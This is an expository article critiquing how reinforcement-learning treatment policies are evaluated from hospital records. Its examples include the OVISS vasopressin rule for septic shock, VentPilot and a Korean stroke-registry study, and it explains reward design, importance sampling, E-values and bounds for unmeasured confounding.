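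The team learned its rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. It then evaluated the rule on an internal validation set of 628 other patients from those hospitals, and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals in three external databases.

### The hourly decision and its reward

The records run in one-hour steps from the first hour after the onset of shock. They stop when the patient has been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, leaves intensive care or reaches 120 hours. The rule covers only whether to start vasopressin at each step, not the dose or when to stop the drug. The team trained it by fitted Q-iteration with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour.

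The reward combines survival with several short-term signs of improvement. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal written for intensive care doctors, lists its parts:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death, counted in the last hour | −20 |
| Each hour of survival | +1 |
| Lactate, a marker of poor circulation, falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure reaches the target of 65 mmHg within four hours | +1 |
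| SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

Some of these values can give a patient who dies as high a score as one who survives. The Bottom Line compares a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours with one who dies there after 44. Counting only survival time and death, both score 24. With the discount factor included, the patient who died scores slightly higher, at 22.8 against 21.4.

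The short-term rewards can also add up. If the team compared each hour's SOFA score with the score six hours later, a single lasting fall would earn 3 points in each of six hours, for a total of 18, almost enough to offset a death. Murray and colleagues raise this general concern and ask for a further test in which the short-term rewards can never outweigh the penalty for dying. Rewarding a lower norepinephrine dose also favours vasopressin for an effect that was already known, because vasopressin lets doctors lower that dose whether or not it saves lives.

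### How far the rule departs from practice

The table compares the rule with what doctors did in the external databases. The medians cover only patients who started vasopressin, or would have started it under the rule.

| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 3,186 (31%) | 8,884 (87%) |
| Median time after onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 µg/kg/min | 0.20 µg/kg/min |
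| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start | 3.6 mmol/L | 2.5 mmol/L |

The rule changes how many patients get vasopressin more than when they get it, although reports of the study stressed earlier treatment. At least 5,698 of the 10,217 patients (56%) never received vasopressin but would have under the rule. The median start moves by one hour, and in the Boston database the rule started vasopressin an hour later than doctors did.

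### The estimated value

Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated the rule's value by weighted importance sampling, the method used for the AI Clinician. On the validation data, the rule's average reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The internal validation set consisted of 628 patients treated at the hospitals where the team had trained the rule. On that set alone, the difference was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129, too wide to tell whether the rule is better or worse than the doctors.

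It is hard to say what 31 points would mean for patients, and the reported figures cannot be converted into a number of lives. The team also gave a difference for each part of the reward: 29 for mortality, 32 for blood pressure, 28 for the SOFA score, 35 for norepinephrine and 25 for lactate. These add up to 149, so they cannot be on the same scale as the total. The 29 for mortality is more than the whole penalty for a death.

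The main article doesn't report an effective sample size, which is essential here because the rule differs so much from practice. The published counts allow a rough estimate. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 338 started in the recommended hour. All other patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin started it in a different hour or not at all, so their treatment departed from the rule at some point.

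If these counts refer to the external patients and the rule allows only one action per hour, the 338 patients would have to represent all 8,884 for whom the rule would start vasopressin, so each would count for about 26. Another 509 patients, who neither received the drug nor had it recommended, would represent the other 1,333. The effective sample size would then be at most about 440 out of 10,217. At the same ratio, the internal set would have an effective sample size of about 27, which is consistent with its very wide interval. Capping the weights or softening the rule could raise these effective sample sizes.

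The weights also depend heavily on the small probability that doctors start vasopressin in any given hour. Suppose that probability is 3% and the rule starts vasopressin in the fourth hour. A patient whose treatment matches the rule has a weight of 1 / (0.97³ × 0.03), or about 37. If the analyst's model estimates the probability at 2% instead, the weight becomes 53. The Bottom Line criticizes the article for not reporting how accurately its model reproduced the doctors' decisions.

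### Concordance with the rule

The result that attracted most attention came from a different calculation, a concordance analysis, which compares patients whose care matched a rule with patients whose care did not. For each hour, Kalimouttou and colleagues recorded whether the doctors' decision agreed with the rule's. They fitted a logistic regression for death, weighting the records to adjust for measured differences between patients. The odds of dying in hospital were lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

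This odds ratio does not estimate the value of the rule or compare the rule with usual care. All the patients received usual care, which sometimes agreed with the rule and sometimes did not. An hour also counts as a match when the doctors and the rule both withheld vasopressin. A match in one hour does not mean that the doctors followed the rule for the whole stay, because they may have departed from it in the next hour.

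The two quantities can even point in opposite directions. The figures in this table are invented, and the decision is reduced to a single choice:

| Patients | Share | Rule | Doctors already agree | Mortality if care matches | Mortality if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | half | Withhold | 95% | 18% | 32% |
| Very ill | half | Start | 20% | 54% | 50% |

After perfect adjustment for severity, mortality is 36% when care matches the rule and 41% when it doesn't, an odds ratio of 0.81, the same as in OVISS. But the doctors already withhold the drug from nearly all the less ill patients, so adopting the rule would mainly change the care of the very ill, whom it harms. Mortality would rise from 34.75% under the doctors' own practice to 36% under the rule.

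OVISS probably does not contain this pattern. In the invented example, the whole apparent benefit comes from patients for whom the rule never recommends vasopressin, but in OVISS the association was neutral among those patients. The example still shows why the odds ratio cannot replace an estimate of value, even without hidden confounding.

A small Spanish study shows how easily care that matches a rule can be associated with better survival. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when care followed the protocol and 52.6% when it did not. After adjustment, the odds of death were 2.27 times as high when care did not follow the protocol (95% interval 1.08 to 4.85).

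That association is stronger than the one in OVISS, although this rule forbids many of the early starts that OVISS recommends. One possible reason is that the 98 patients whose care followed the protocol were probably less ill from the start. The published figures imply that 63 of them were on low norepinephrine doses and did not receive vasopressin, while two-thirds of the patients whose care did not follow the protocol had reached the threshold and did not get the drug. De Nadal warns that adjustment may not have removed such differences.

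### The robustness checks

Kalimouttou and colleagues ran many checks, mostly on the concordance result. They reported an E-value of 1.46, meaning that an unmeasured confounder could explain the association away if it were linked to both matching care and death by a risk ratio of at least 1.46 each. The E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect is about 1.27. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and Murray and colleagues add antibiotics to the list. Any of these could plausibly be that strong a confounder.

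The team also added hospital and intensive care unit characteristics to the analysis of the Pittsburgh database. The odds ratio was 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01). This is in the same direction as the main result, but the interval just includes 1, which means no effect.

Two falsification tests were used to check for associations that should not exist. In one, the outcome was changed from death to death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and it had no clear association with matching care (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This test can reveal some faults in the analysis, but it has little power to detect the main concern, that sicker patients may have been less likely to receive matching care, because they would die more often in both odd and even hours.

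The other test replaced the learned rule with "start vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock". Matching that rule was not associated with lower mortality either (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This strengthens the study, because it shows that agreement with an arbitrary rule does not automatically look beneficial in these data. The result also does not support giving everyone vasopressin early.

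Several of the sensitivity analyses weakened the findings:

- With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the estimated reward was similar, but the odds ratio moved to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11).
- With two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, the results were no longer statistically significant.
- With equal weights for all parts of the reward, they were not significant either.

The first of these is the least surprising, because at 0.95 per hour a death two days ahead counts for only 9% of its penalty, compared with 62% at 0.99, so the algorithm gives much less weight to preventing it. Equal weighting also makes death less important, as Murray and colleagues point out. The result with two-hour steps is harder to explain, because neither the patients nor the purpose of treatment changes. To use the rule, a doctor would have to believe that the hourly version reflects something real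 that the two-hour version misses.

### What clinicians made of it

Some clinicians read the study as support for what they already did. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presented the odds ratio as the effect of earlier treatment compared with usual care, an effect the concordance analysis did not estimate. The article quotes the intensive care specialist Natalie Achamallah, who took OVISS as evidence that outcomes are better with an earlier start but did not think it showed that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. The emergency physician Lesnick called the study interesting but not practice-changing.

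The more technical objections are about whether the rule's advice is safe and the comparisons fair. The Bottom Line notes that fitted Q-iteration can select actions that doctors never took in a given state, and that the team applied no penalty for this. The model also lacked information that doctors use at the bedside, such as heart ultrasound and the patient's response to fluids. The team capped the largest weights in the concordance analysis, and The Bottom Line asks how many. It would still welcome a clinical test of such a system, with a doctor checking the advice.

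Murray and colleagues criticise the simple rules the team used for comparison. One started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 µg/kg/min, another at a lactate above 4 mmol/L, and the third when blood pressure was still low 12 hours after onset. All three did worse than the doctors' practice. But doctors already started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37 µg/kg/min, so the 0.7 threshold was easy to beat. Murray and colleagues suggest using a norepinephrine threshold of 0.25 µg/kg/min, a lactate threshold of 2 mmol/L or a start at six hours. If one of these simple rules did as well as the learned one, hospitals would not need the algorithm.

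They also find the apparent benefit larger than earlier research suggests. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Those trials did not test when best to start, so better timing could still have a larger effect. One of them, VASST, found a possible benefit in less severe shock, though the evidence that the effect differed by severity was weak (p = 0.10).

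Kalimouttou's team had conceded in the original article that confounding might have obscured the true effects and that the records did not fully capture clinicians' judgement. The team called for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside, but defended the study by pointing to its four databases and its similar results across age, sex and race. This breadth is good evidence that the rule doesn't fit only one hospital, but weaker evidence against confounding, because doctors in many hospitals may respond to the same unrecorded signs.

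### Randomised trials of earlier vasopressin

A large trial of when to start vasopressin was already under way when OVISS appeared. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, VASSPR, which ran at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternated monthly between two strategies, starting with one chosen at random. Under one strategy, doctors started vasopressin when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Under the other, they waited until 0.4. Doctors could depart from the strategy, but the analysis grouped all patients by the strategy their hospital was scheduled to follow. The difference in 28-day mortality is therefore the difference in value between the two policies as doctors actually apply them.

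Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reported in October that a study of 3,959 patients at 13 American hospitals, evidently this trial, had found no benefit from starting vasopressin early. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported in November that an earlier start does not lower mortality.

The trial counts strongly against the popular reading of the OVISS study. It did not test the OVISS rule itself, which considers lactate, organ failure and time since onset as well as the norepinephrine dose. The trial's planners expected 33% of patients to die within 28 days under the later strategy. If earlier treatment multiplied the odds of death by 0.81, that figure would fall to about 28.5%, and a trial of this size would have had a good chance of detecting the difference.

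The rule could still be better than either threshold if it picks the right moment for each patient. It has less room to improve on them by choosing which patients to treat, since it gives vasopressin to 87% of patients. Only a trial that assigned some patients or hospitals to the rule could show whether it is better. Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock* describes a smaller trial that also compares dose thresholds. Its planned enrollment is 300 patients, and computer alerts prompt doctors at a norepinephrine dose of either 10 to 20 or 20 to 35 micrograms per minute.

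### VentPilot

VentPilot, a system for setting mechanical ventilators, has the same two kinds of evidence. Researchers from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic and two other American institutions published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. It learns from past records and takes account of intensive care doctors' preferences. In Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, explains what each kind of evidence can support.

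The team developed VentPilot on 3,002 patients and evaluated it on 283 others in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Like the odds ratio in OVISS, these figures come from a weighted comparison of patients under ordinary care, so they do not mean that a hospital would gain three to five ventilator-free days per patient by adopting the system.

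The team estimated the policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation, whereas OVISS had used weighted importance sampling. VentPilot's estimated value was higher than the doctors', but it is measured in units of the study's reward, not days. Fitted Q-evaluation requires a complete record of the patient's state, and Bihorac doubts that ventilator records provide one. A doctor may have changed a setting because of something the data captured poorly, and care may match the algorithm's choices more often in patients who are easier to manage.

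## A Korean stroke registry and the problem of confounding

Stroke severity affects both which drugs doctors prescribe afterwards and how well the patient recovers. A learned policy can therefore look good because it favours the treatments that milder cases received. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) describes a policy that seemed to do better than Korean doctors until Rhee changed how the evaluation scored outcomes. Rhee works for JLK, a medical AI company in Seoul, and had no outside funding for the study.

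### Two decisions and six treatments

The registry holds 129,033 admissions for ischaemic stroke at 20 large South Korean hospitals. Rhee used 44,894 of them, all from after national guidelines changed in April 2018 and with a known outcome at three months. The outcome is the patient's score on the modified Rankin scale, which measures disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

Each record has two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six options. At discharge, 59% of patients received two antiplatelet drugs, which stop blood platelets from clumping. Another 16% received a statin and an anticoagulant, which acts on the proteins that form clots, and 15% received a statin and antiplatelet treatment. The rest received none of these drugs (6%), an anticoagulant alone (2.5%) or a single antiplatelet drug (1.7%).

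Rhee trained policies with five kinds of algorithm (conservative, batch-constrained and implicit Q-learning, a decision transformer, and imitation of the doctors) and designed 14 rewards, but did not run every algorithm with every reward. When all five used the same reward, there was no evidence that any of them improved on the doctors. The main results come from conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data.

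Importance sampling was useless here. The learned policy recommended an anticoagulant alone much more often than the doctors did, so the few patients who had received that treatment got enormous weights. The largest weight was close to a quadrillion, and the effective sample size was 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which doesn't use weights.

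### A gain that disappears

The standard final reward was minus the Rankin score divided by 6, less 0.3 if the patient died and plus 0.1 if the score was 0 or 1. A smaller reward after the first decision reflected the change in stroke severity over 24 hours, but that measurement was missing from about 80% of records. The learned policy's value, estimated by FQE, was 0.0069 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty of 0.2 for patients who deteriorated markedly within 72 hours, the estimated gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). If that gain came entirely from the Rankin scale, it would be equivalent to one patient in 16 or 17 improving by one level.

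Next, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's Rankin score from baseline features. The new final reward was the difference found by subtracting the actual score from the predicted one, divided by 6. A similar model predicted early deterioration, so that the penalty for it could also be measured relative to the prediction.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
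| Standard | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Standard, with deterioration penalty | 0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Prognosis subtracted from final reward, no penalty | 0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Prognosis subtracted from final reward, ordinary penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Prognosis subtracted from both final reward and penalty | 0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

After both subtractions, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.291). The same happened with disability after one year, where the gain among 35,744 patients fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

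Rhee calls the cause "reward-embedded confounding". On this account, the Rankin score mostly reflects how ill the patient was at the start, so when the reward is based on that score, the link between severity and outcome affects the policy's estimated value. Subtracting the prognosis from the reward removes that link, and the apparent benefit disappears.

### Why the subtraction should change nothing

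This account has a problem. Let G be a patient's total reward, X₀ the features recorded at admission, f any function of them and c a constant. Then for every policy π

E[ G + c · f(X₀) ] = V(π) + c · E[ f(X₀) ]

where the expectation on the left assumes treatment by π. The last term is the same whichever policy is in use, because treatment cannot alter what the hospital recorded on admission. It cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from another's.

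Suppose half of all patients have mild strokes and half have severe ones, with predicted Rankin scores of 1 and 4. Under the doctors, the average scores match these predictions. Under a new policy, they would be 0.9 and 3.8. The new policy's overall average would be 2.35 and the doctors' 2.50, an advantage of 0.15 for the new policy. Subtracting the predicted scores changes these averages to −0.15 and 0, so the advantage is still 0.15. A reward can therefore strongly reflect severity without biasing the true comparison.

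So if the estimated gain falls after the subtraction, then either the estimates contain error, the new reward differs in some other way, or the numbers are for different policies.

Error in the fitted estimates could easily be large enough. Suppose that no treatment has any effect in the same two groups, and that doctors give drug A to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, and drug B to everyone else. A regression that adjusts fully for severity finds no difference between the drugs. But if it captures only 95% of severity's influence and attributes the other 5% to the drugs, drug B seems to lower the Rankin score by 0.09 relative to drug A, and giving everybody drug B seems 0.045 better than the doctors' choices. On the reward's scale that is 0.0075, about the size of Rhee's first gain. Subtracting the prognosis before fitting the regression removes severity's influence, so the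 regression can't attribute it to the drugs.

This is ordinary confounding by severity, which the analysis failed to remove even though the records included severity. The bias favours the learned policy because sicker patients get certain treatments and do worse, which makes those treatments look harmful. An algorithm trained to maximise reward then avoids them. The policy of never treating sepsis looked good for a similar reason.

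Rhee's new final reward also drops the extra 0.3 penalty for death and the 0.1 bonus for a good recovery, neither of which depends on baseline features. When a patient dies instead of surviving with the worst disability, the standard reward is lower by 0.467 and the new one by 0.167. A policy that prevented one such death per 100 patients would gain 0.0047 under the standard reward and 0.0017 under the new one. The difference of 0.003 is almost as large as the fall from 0.0069 to 0.0033.

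It is also unclear whether the prognosis model used only what was known at admission. It used 743 features, while the policy used 421. According to the paper, the smaller set leaves out disability at discharge, length of stay and discharge destination, which suggests that the larger set may have included them. A prediction based on disability at discharge would already contain part of the treatment's effect, so subtracting that prediction would remove real benefit.

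Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, so the rows of the table describe different policies. The effective sample size rose from 0.21% with the standard reward to 2.5% with the prognosis subtracted, which could not have happened if the policy had stayed the same.

### What the study can separate

The main comparison mixes all of these changes, but some of the other results narrow down the possible causes. The one-year rewards had no term for death or good recovery, and apart from the doubt about discharge variables, the two versions differ only by a function of baseline features, so the fall of 0.0137 must come from estimation error or from the new policy. A perfect learning algorithm would have found the same policy with either reward, so a changed policy would indicate imperfect fitting.

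The last two rows of the table support the same conclusion. They differ only in whether the expected deterioration is subtracted from the penalty, yet their estimates differ by 0.0090, nearly as much as the largest gain reported for the three-month outcome. The paper reports a p-value of 0.279 for this difference, which is hard to reconcile with two intervals that barely overlap. Rhee also reports that subtracting the prognosis from the final reward explains 218.6% of the fall from 0.0101 to 0.0025. The share exceeds 100% because the estimate first fell by 0.0167 and then rose by 0.0090.

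Rhee also ran a simpler analysis with no learned policy, fitting one outcome model to patients discharged with a statin and another to those without, then averaging the difference in predictions. The estimated benefit was 0.0355 with the raw outcome and 0.0088 after subtracting the prognosis. Both figures compare the same treatments in the same patients on the same scale, so the true benefit is the same for both and must lie far outside at least one of their narrow confidence intervals. Elsewhere, however, the paper gives an average benefit of 0.006 Rankin levels for what appears to be the same analysis with the raw outcome, whereas 0.0355 corresponds to 0.21 levels.

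Rhee's practical conclusion still holds, because the study gives no good reason to think that the policy would improve on the doctors. But the explanation should be different. The fault is most likely in the fitted models, and other estimates support this. With the standard reward, a doubly robust estimate differed from FQE by 0.055, eight times the gain in question, but the difference was only 0.007 with the prognosis subtracted.

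Subtracting the prognosis is still a good idea, for the same reason that a baseline helps in importance sampling. It leaves less variation for the regression to explain, and the result is probably more accurate if the prediction uses only admission data. An analyst could also use the subtraction to test the estimator, by fixing one policy, keeping every other part of the reward the same, and running FQE with and without it. Any difference between the results would be estimation error.

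### Hidden confounders and the E-value

Better fitting can adjust for stroke severity only as far as the registry records it, and another of Rhee's analyses suggests that the registry didn't record enough. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that causes clots, recurrence of any kind of stroke was one percentage point higher in those given anticoagulants, even after adjustment (p = 0.019), although guidelines recommend anticoagulants for these patients. Rhee warns against believing the result, because the treated patients had more severe strokes to begin with and the comparison group had only 527 people.

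The E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced it with a study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The study had not adjusted for smoking. Suppose that smoking multiplies the risk of death by at most RR_UD and is at most RR_EU times as common in one group as in the other. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) shows that it can then inflate the observed risk ratio by no more than

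B = RR_UD × RR_EU / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1)

If smoking quadrupled the risk and was twice as common among formula-feeding mothers, B would be 8/5 = 1.6, and a risk ratio of at least 3.9/1.6 = 2.4 would remain. The E-value comes from setting both strengths to the same number E and asking when B equals the whole observed ratio RR. That gives E² = RR × (2E − 1), and the solution is

E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

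The E-value is 7.3 for a risk ratio of 3.9 and 3.0 for 1.8, the lower end of the confidence interval. If a risk ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first. When the outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Both steps are needed to reproduce the E-value in the vasopressin study from its odds ratio of 0.81. The square root is 0.9, its inverse is 1.11, and the formula gives 1.46.

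An E-value of 2 is more reassuring in a study that has adjusted for the obvious confounders than in one that has adjusted for hardly any. VanderWeele and Ding suggest calculating how much bias each measured confounder would have caused if the study had left it out, to see how strong an unmeasured confounder could realistically be. The E-value does not account for measurement error or for bias from how patients came to be in the study.

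Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101 and argues that the result passes the usual check for hidden confounding while failing the reward test. But the E-value is this large because of how Rhee calculated it. The formula takes a risk ratio, which Rhee obtained by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. The standard error shrinks as data accumulate, so even a tiny effect can have a very large E-value. Under another assumption about how many of the repeated estimates were independent, Rhee's own figure becomes 302. VanderWeele and Ding stress that more data alone should not raise the E-value in this way.

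The usual conversion for continuous outcomes divides the difference by the outcome's standard deviation, multiplies by 0.91 and takes the exponential to get an approximate risk ratio. The Rankin score had a standard deviation of 1.7, or 0.28 on the reward's scale. The gain is therefore 0.036 standard deviations, which gives an approximate risk ratio of 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. A very weak hidden confounder could account for the whole gain. Rhee acknowledges that the paper's method is non-standard and probably overstates the E-value. Rhee still maintains that the high figure shows a blind spot in E-values, but the usual conversion does not produce a high figure.

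Even a correct E-value is poorly suited to this problem, because it describes the association between one treatment and one outcome. Two policies can differ over six treatments on two occasions, and a hidden factor might influence the choice of treatment on both.

### Why many confounded decisions defeat the bounds

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, put limits on the value of a policy instead. They assume that a hidden factor u can change the doctors' odds of choosing one action over another by at most a factor Γ (gamma). For any two patients with the same recorded history h,

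[ μ(a | h, u) / μ(a′ | h, u) ] ÷ [ μ(a | h, u′) / μ(a′ | h, u′) ] ≤ Γ

where μ is the behaviour policy. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, doctors might treat 59% of the patients who look robust at the bedside and 41% of those who look frail, although the records of both groups are identical.

A small example in the paper shows what happens when this influence is repeated. Half the patients are robust and survive whatever is done. The other half are frail and die whatever is done. Treatment makes no difference, so every policy has a survival rate of 50%. Doctors decide afresh at each step with the probabilities just given. The patients who happen to receive treatment every time are increasingly the robust ones, and the evaluation credits the treatment with their survival. With Γ = 2 and unlimited data, the estimates are:

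| Decisions | Estimated survival, "always treat" | Estimated survival, "never treat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% |
| 5 | 85% | 15% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% |
| 18 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The AI Clinician's records have at most 18 steps. Over that many steps, a hidden preference too slight to notice in any single decision could make a useless treatment look highly effective.

Worst-case bounds have to allow for this. The true probability of an action can be as much as Γ times the recorded one, so each step's importance ratio may be too large by a factor of Γ, and the errors multiply. If estimated survival is 80%, Γ is a modest 1.5, and hidden factors affect one decision, the simplest lower bound is 80%/1.5 = 53%. With five such decisions it is 11%, and with 18 it is 0.05%. The upper bound exceeds 100% after the first. A more refined calculation can tighten these bounds, but the table shows that the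 bias itself can grow exponentially, so no valid bounds under this model can stay narrow.

### Limiting the confounding to one decision

Namkoong and colleagues get useful bounds by assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision, at a known step. The assumption is meant for cases where an expert makes an initial judgement and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements.

An invented example with a single decision shows where the improvement comes from. Half of all patients receive antibiotics on arrival, and 80% of them survive. Of the other half, 60% survive. To evaluate "antibiotics for everybody", an analyst only needs to bound how the untreated patients would have done with antibiotics, since the treated patients' outcomes are known. Under the model, the untreated patients resemble the treated ones after the treated ones are reweighted, with weights that differ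 by at most a factor of Γ. In the worst case, each death among the treated patients counts Γ times as much as each survival. For Γ = 2, the untreated patients' survival with antibiotics would then be 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = 67%, and the lower bound for the policy is the average of 80% and 67%, or 73%.

The same reasoning in the opposite direction gives an upper bound of 67.5% for "antibiotics for nobody". Antibiotics are therefore better even if hidden factors doubled the odds of treatment. The two bounds meet at Γ = 2.7, which is called the design sensitivity. They would meet at 1.15 with the simple method of multiplying or dividing by Γ.

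For realistic records, the analyst estimates the worst-case average with a regression that penalizes overestimates Γ times as much as underestimates. Importance weights account for the unconfounded decisions before and after the confounded one. The analyst needs one regression for each action available at the confounded step, rather than one for every possible sequence of later actions.

The test used the sepsis simulator that Tang and Wiens later adapted, with at most five steps. Namkoong's team compared policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the first step. After that, all of them acted optimally. In the simulated records, a hidden variable made the first antibiotic more likely for patients who were going to improve anyway. With a true Γ of 2, ordinary off-policy evaluation exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics. The new bounds still showed that giving them was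 better, while the simple bounds were too wide to show which choice was better. With a true Γ of 5, the new bounds supported antibiotics up to an assumed Γ of 5.6, and the simple ones only up to 1.75.

The bounds can also help reveal a false result. In a simulation of speech therapy for children with autism, where the true Γ was 2, standard evaluation ranked the worse of two programmes higher. The bounds at Γ = 2 showed that hidden confounding could account for that programme's apparent advantage.

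These results assume that only one decision is confounded and that we know which one, but the data cannot confirm this. The assumption is plausible for starting antibiotics on arrival, because doctors may know of illnesses not yet in the record. It fits vasopressor doses poorly, since doctors reassess the patient before every change. In the stroke registry, unrecorded judgement could have influenced both the acute treatment and the prescription at discharge. Namkoong and colleagues say that allowing for even two to five confounded decisions would need a different method, because the optimisation becomes much harder. Their bounds also rely on importance weights, which work poorly when there is little overlap, and for this reason the estimates became unreliable beyond about ten steps.

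### Newer bounds and the choice of Γ

Other researchers allow confounding at every step but restrict its form. One result that Rawat reviews assumes a "memoryless" hidden variable, which carries nothing over from one step to the next. Such a variable might describe a passing impression at the bedside, but not lasting frailty, the confounder in the example with robust and frail patients. Another result in the review subtracts a worst-case penalty at each round of a calculation much like FQE. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) studies a lasting hidden factor by concealing which patients in the sepsis simulator have diabetes. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case result, and uses the sensitivity of the recorded vital signs as a stand-in for the unknown effect of diabetes.

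For single decisions, *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives the narrowest bounds that a similar model permits. The model lets the true odds of treatment differ from the odds estimated from the records by up to a factor of Γ. If half of similar patients were treated and Γ = 2, the worst-case estimate gives the worst third of the treated patients' outcomes a weight of 1.5 each and the rest a weight of 0.75.

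This caution leads to smaller improvements when confounding is weak. In simulations with a true Γ of 2, policies learned from these bounds improved on random treatment by 1.12 points, compared with 1.30 for a standard doubly robust method. At a true Γ of 6, where confounding is stronger, the policies learned from the bounds did better, improving by 0.89 points compared with 0.18 for the standard method.

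Hess and colleagues also tried the method on the International Stroke Trial, the aspirin trial from the 1990s, after deliberately adding confounding. They removed 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then deleted the blood pressure column. Their method produced the best policy, with Γ set to 24. But with four treatment groups of equal size, removing patients this way changes the odds of any treatment by a factor of about 3 at most. The value of Γ that worked best for learning a policy therefore did not show how much confounding there was.

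Another approach evaluates policies that raise or lower each patient's odds of treatment instead of fixing the treatment outright. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) derives bounds for these policies. *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) increases Γ from 1 until the bounds on the effect include zero, and reports that value as the result's robustness. It also notes that if doctors act on unrecorded information, a policy that treats similar-looking patients at the same rates as the doctors did differs from the doctors' own policy and could do worse, because it assigns treatments without that information.

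With all these methods, somebody must decide which values of Γ are believable. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who made the decisions. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses outside evidence where it exists. In a study of job training, eligibility was random, which gave separate bounds on the effect without assuming that there was no hidden confounding. The method takes the smallest Γ at which its own lower bound is no higher than the lower bound from random eligibility.

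Hospital records seldom contain anything like that lottery. Rhee tried instead to use differences in how often hospitals prescribed anticoagulants, which would work if those differences were unrelated to anything else that affects recovery. In ten of 28 checks, patients or care also differed between the hospitals, so Rhee set the result aside.

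## Timing errors in sepsis records

Analysts can introduce confounding when they prepare hospital records for an evaluation. Intensive care staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most reinforcement learning methods need a state and an action at regular intervals. Analysts therefore usually divide each stay into blocks of equal length, average the measurements in each block and combine the doses into one action. Researchers call this temporal resampling, or binning. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports that 43 of the 50 healthcare studies it reviewed had resampled their data.

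The AI Clinician made four-hour time blocks the standard in sepsis studies. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 studies, ten of which used only four-hour blocks.

### Pairing a dose with the wrong blood pressure

Suppose an invented patient has blood pressure readings of 78 mmHg at 5:00, 74 at 7:00 and 58 at 8:30. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:00. The next readings are 68 at 10:00, 72 at 11:30, and 74 at both 13:00 and 15:00. With four-hour blocks starting at 4:00, the averages are 76, 66 and 74. The effect of the drug then depends on how the analyst chooses the state:

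| State paired with the dose | Pressure when the drug started | Next pressure | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last reading before the dose | 58 | 68 | +10 |
| Average of the same block | 66 | 74 | +8 |
| Average of the previous block | 76 | 66 | −10 |

If the state comes from the same block as the dose, the doctor seems to have treated a patient whose pressure was already above the usual target of 65. Two of the three readings in that average came after the drug, so no doctor or algorithm could have used them to decide whether to give it. Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026) examine this error, which they call temporal misalignment, in *Off by a beat*. The remedy is to take the state from the block before the dose, as Sun and Tang did.

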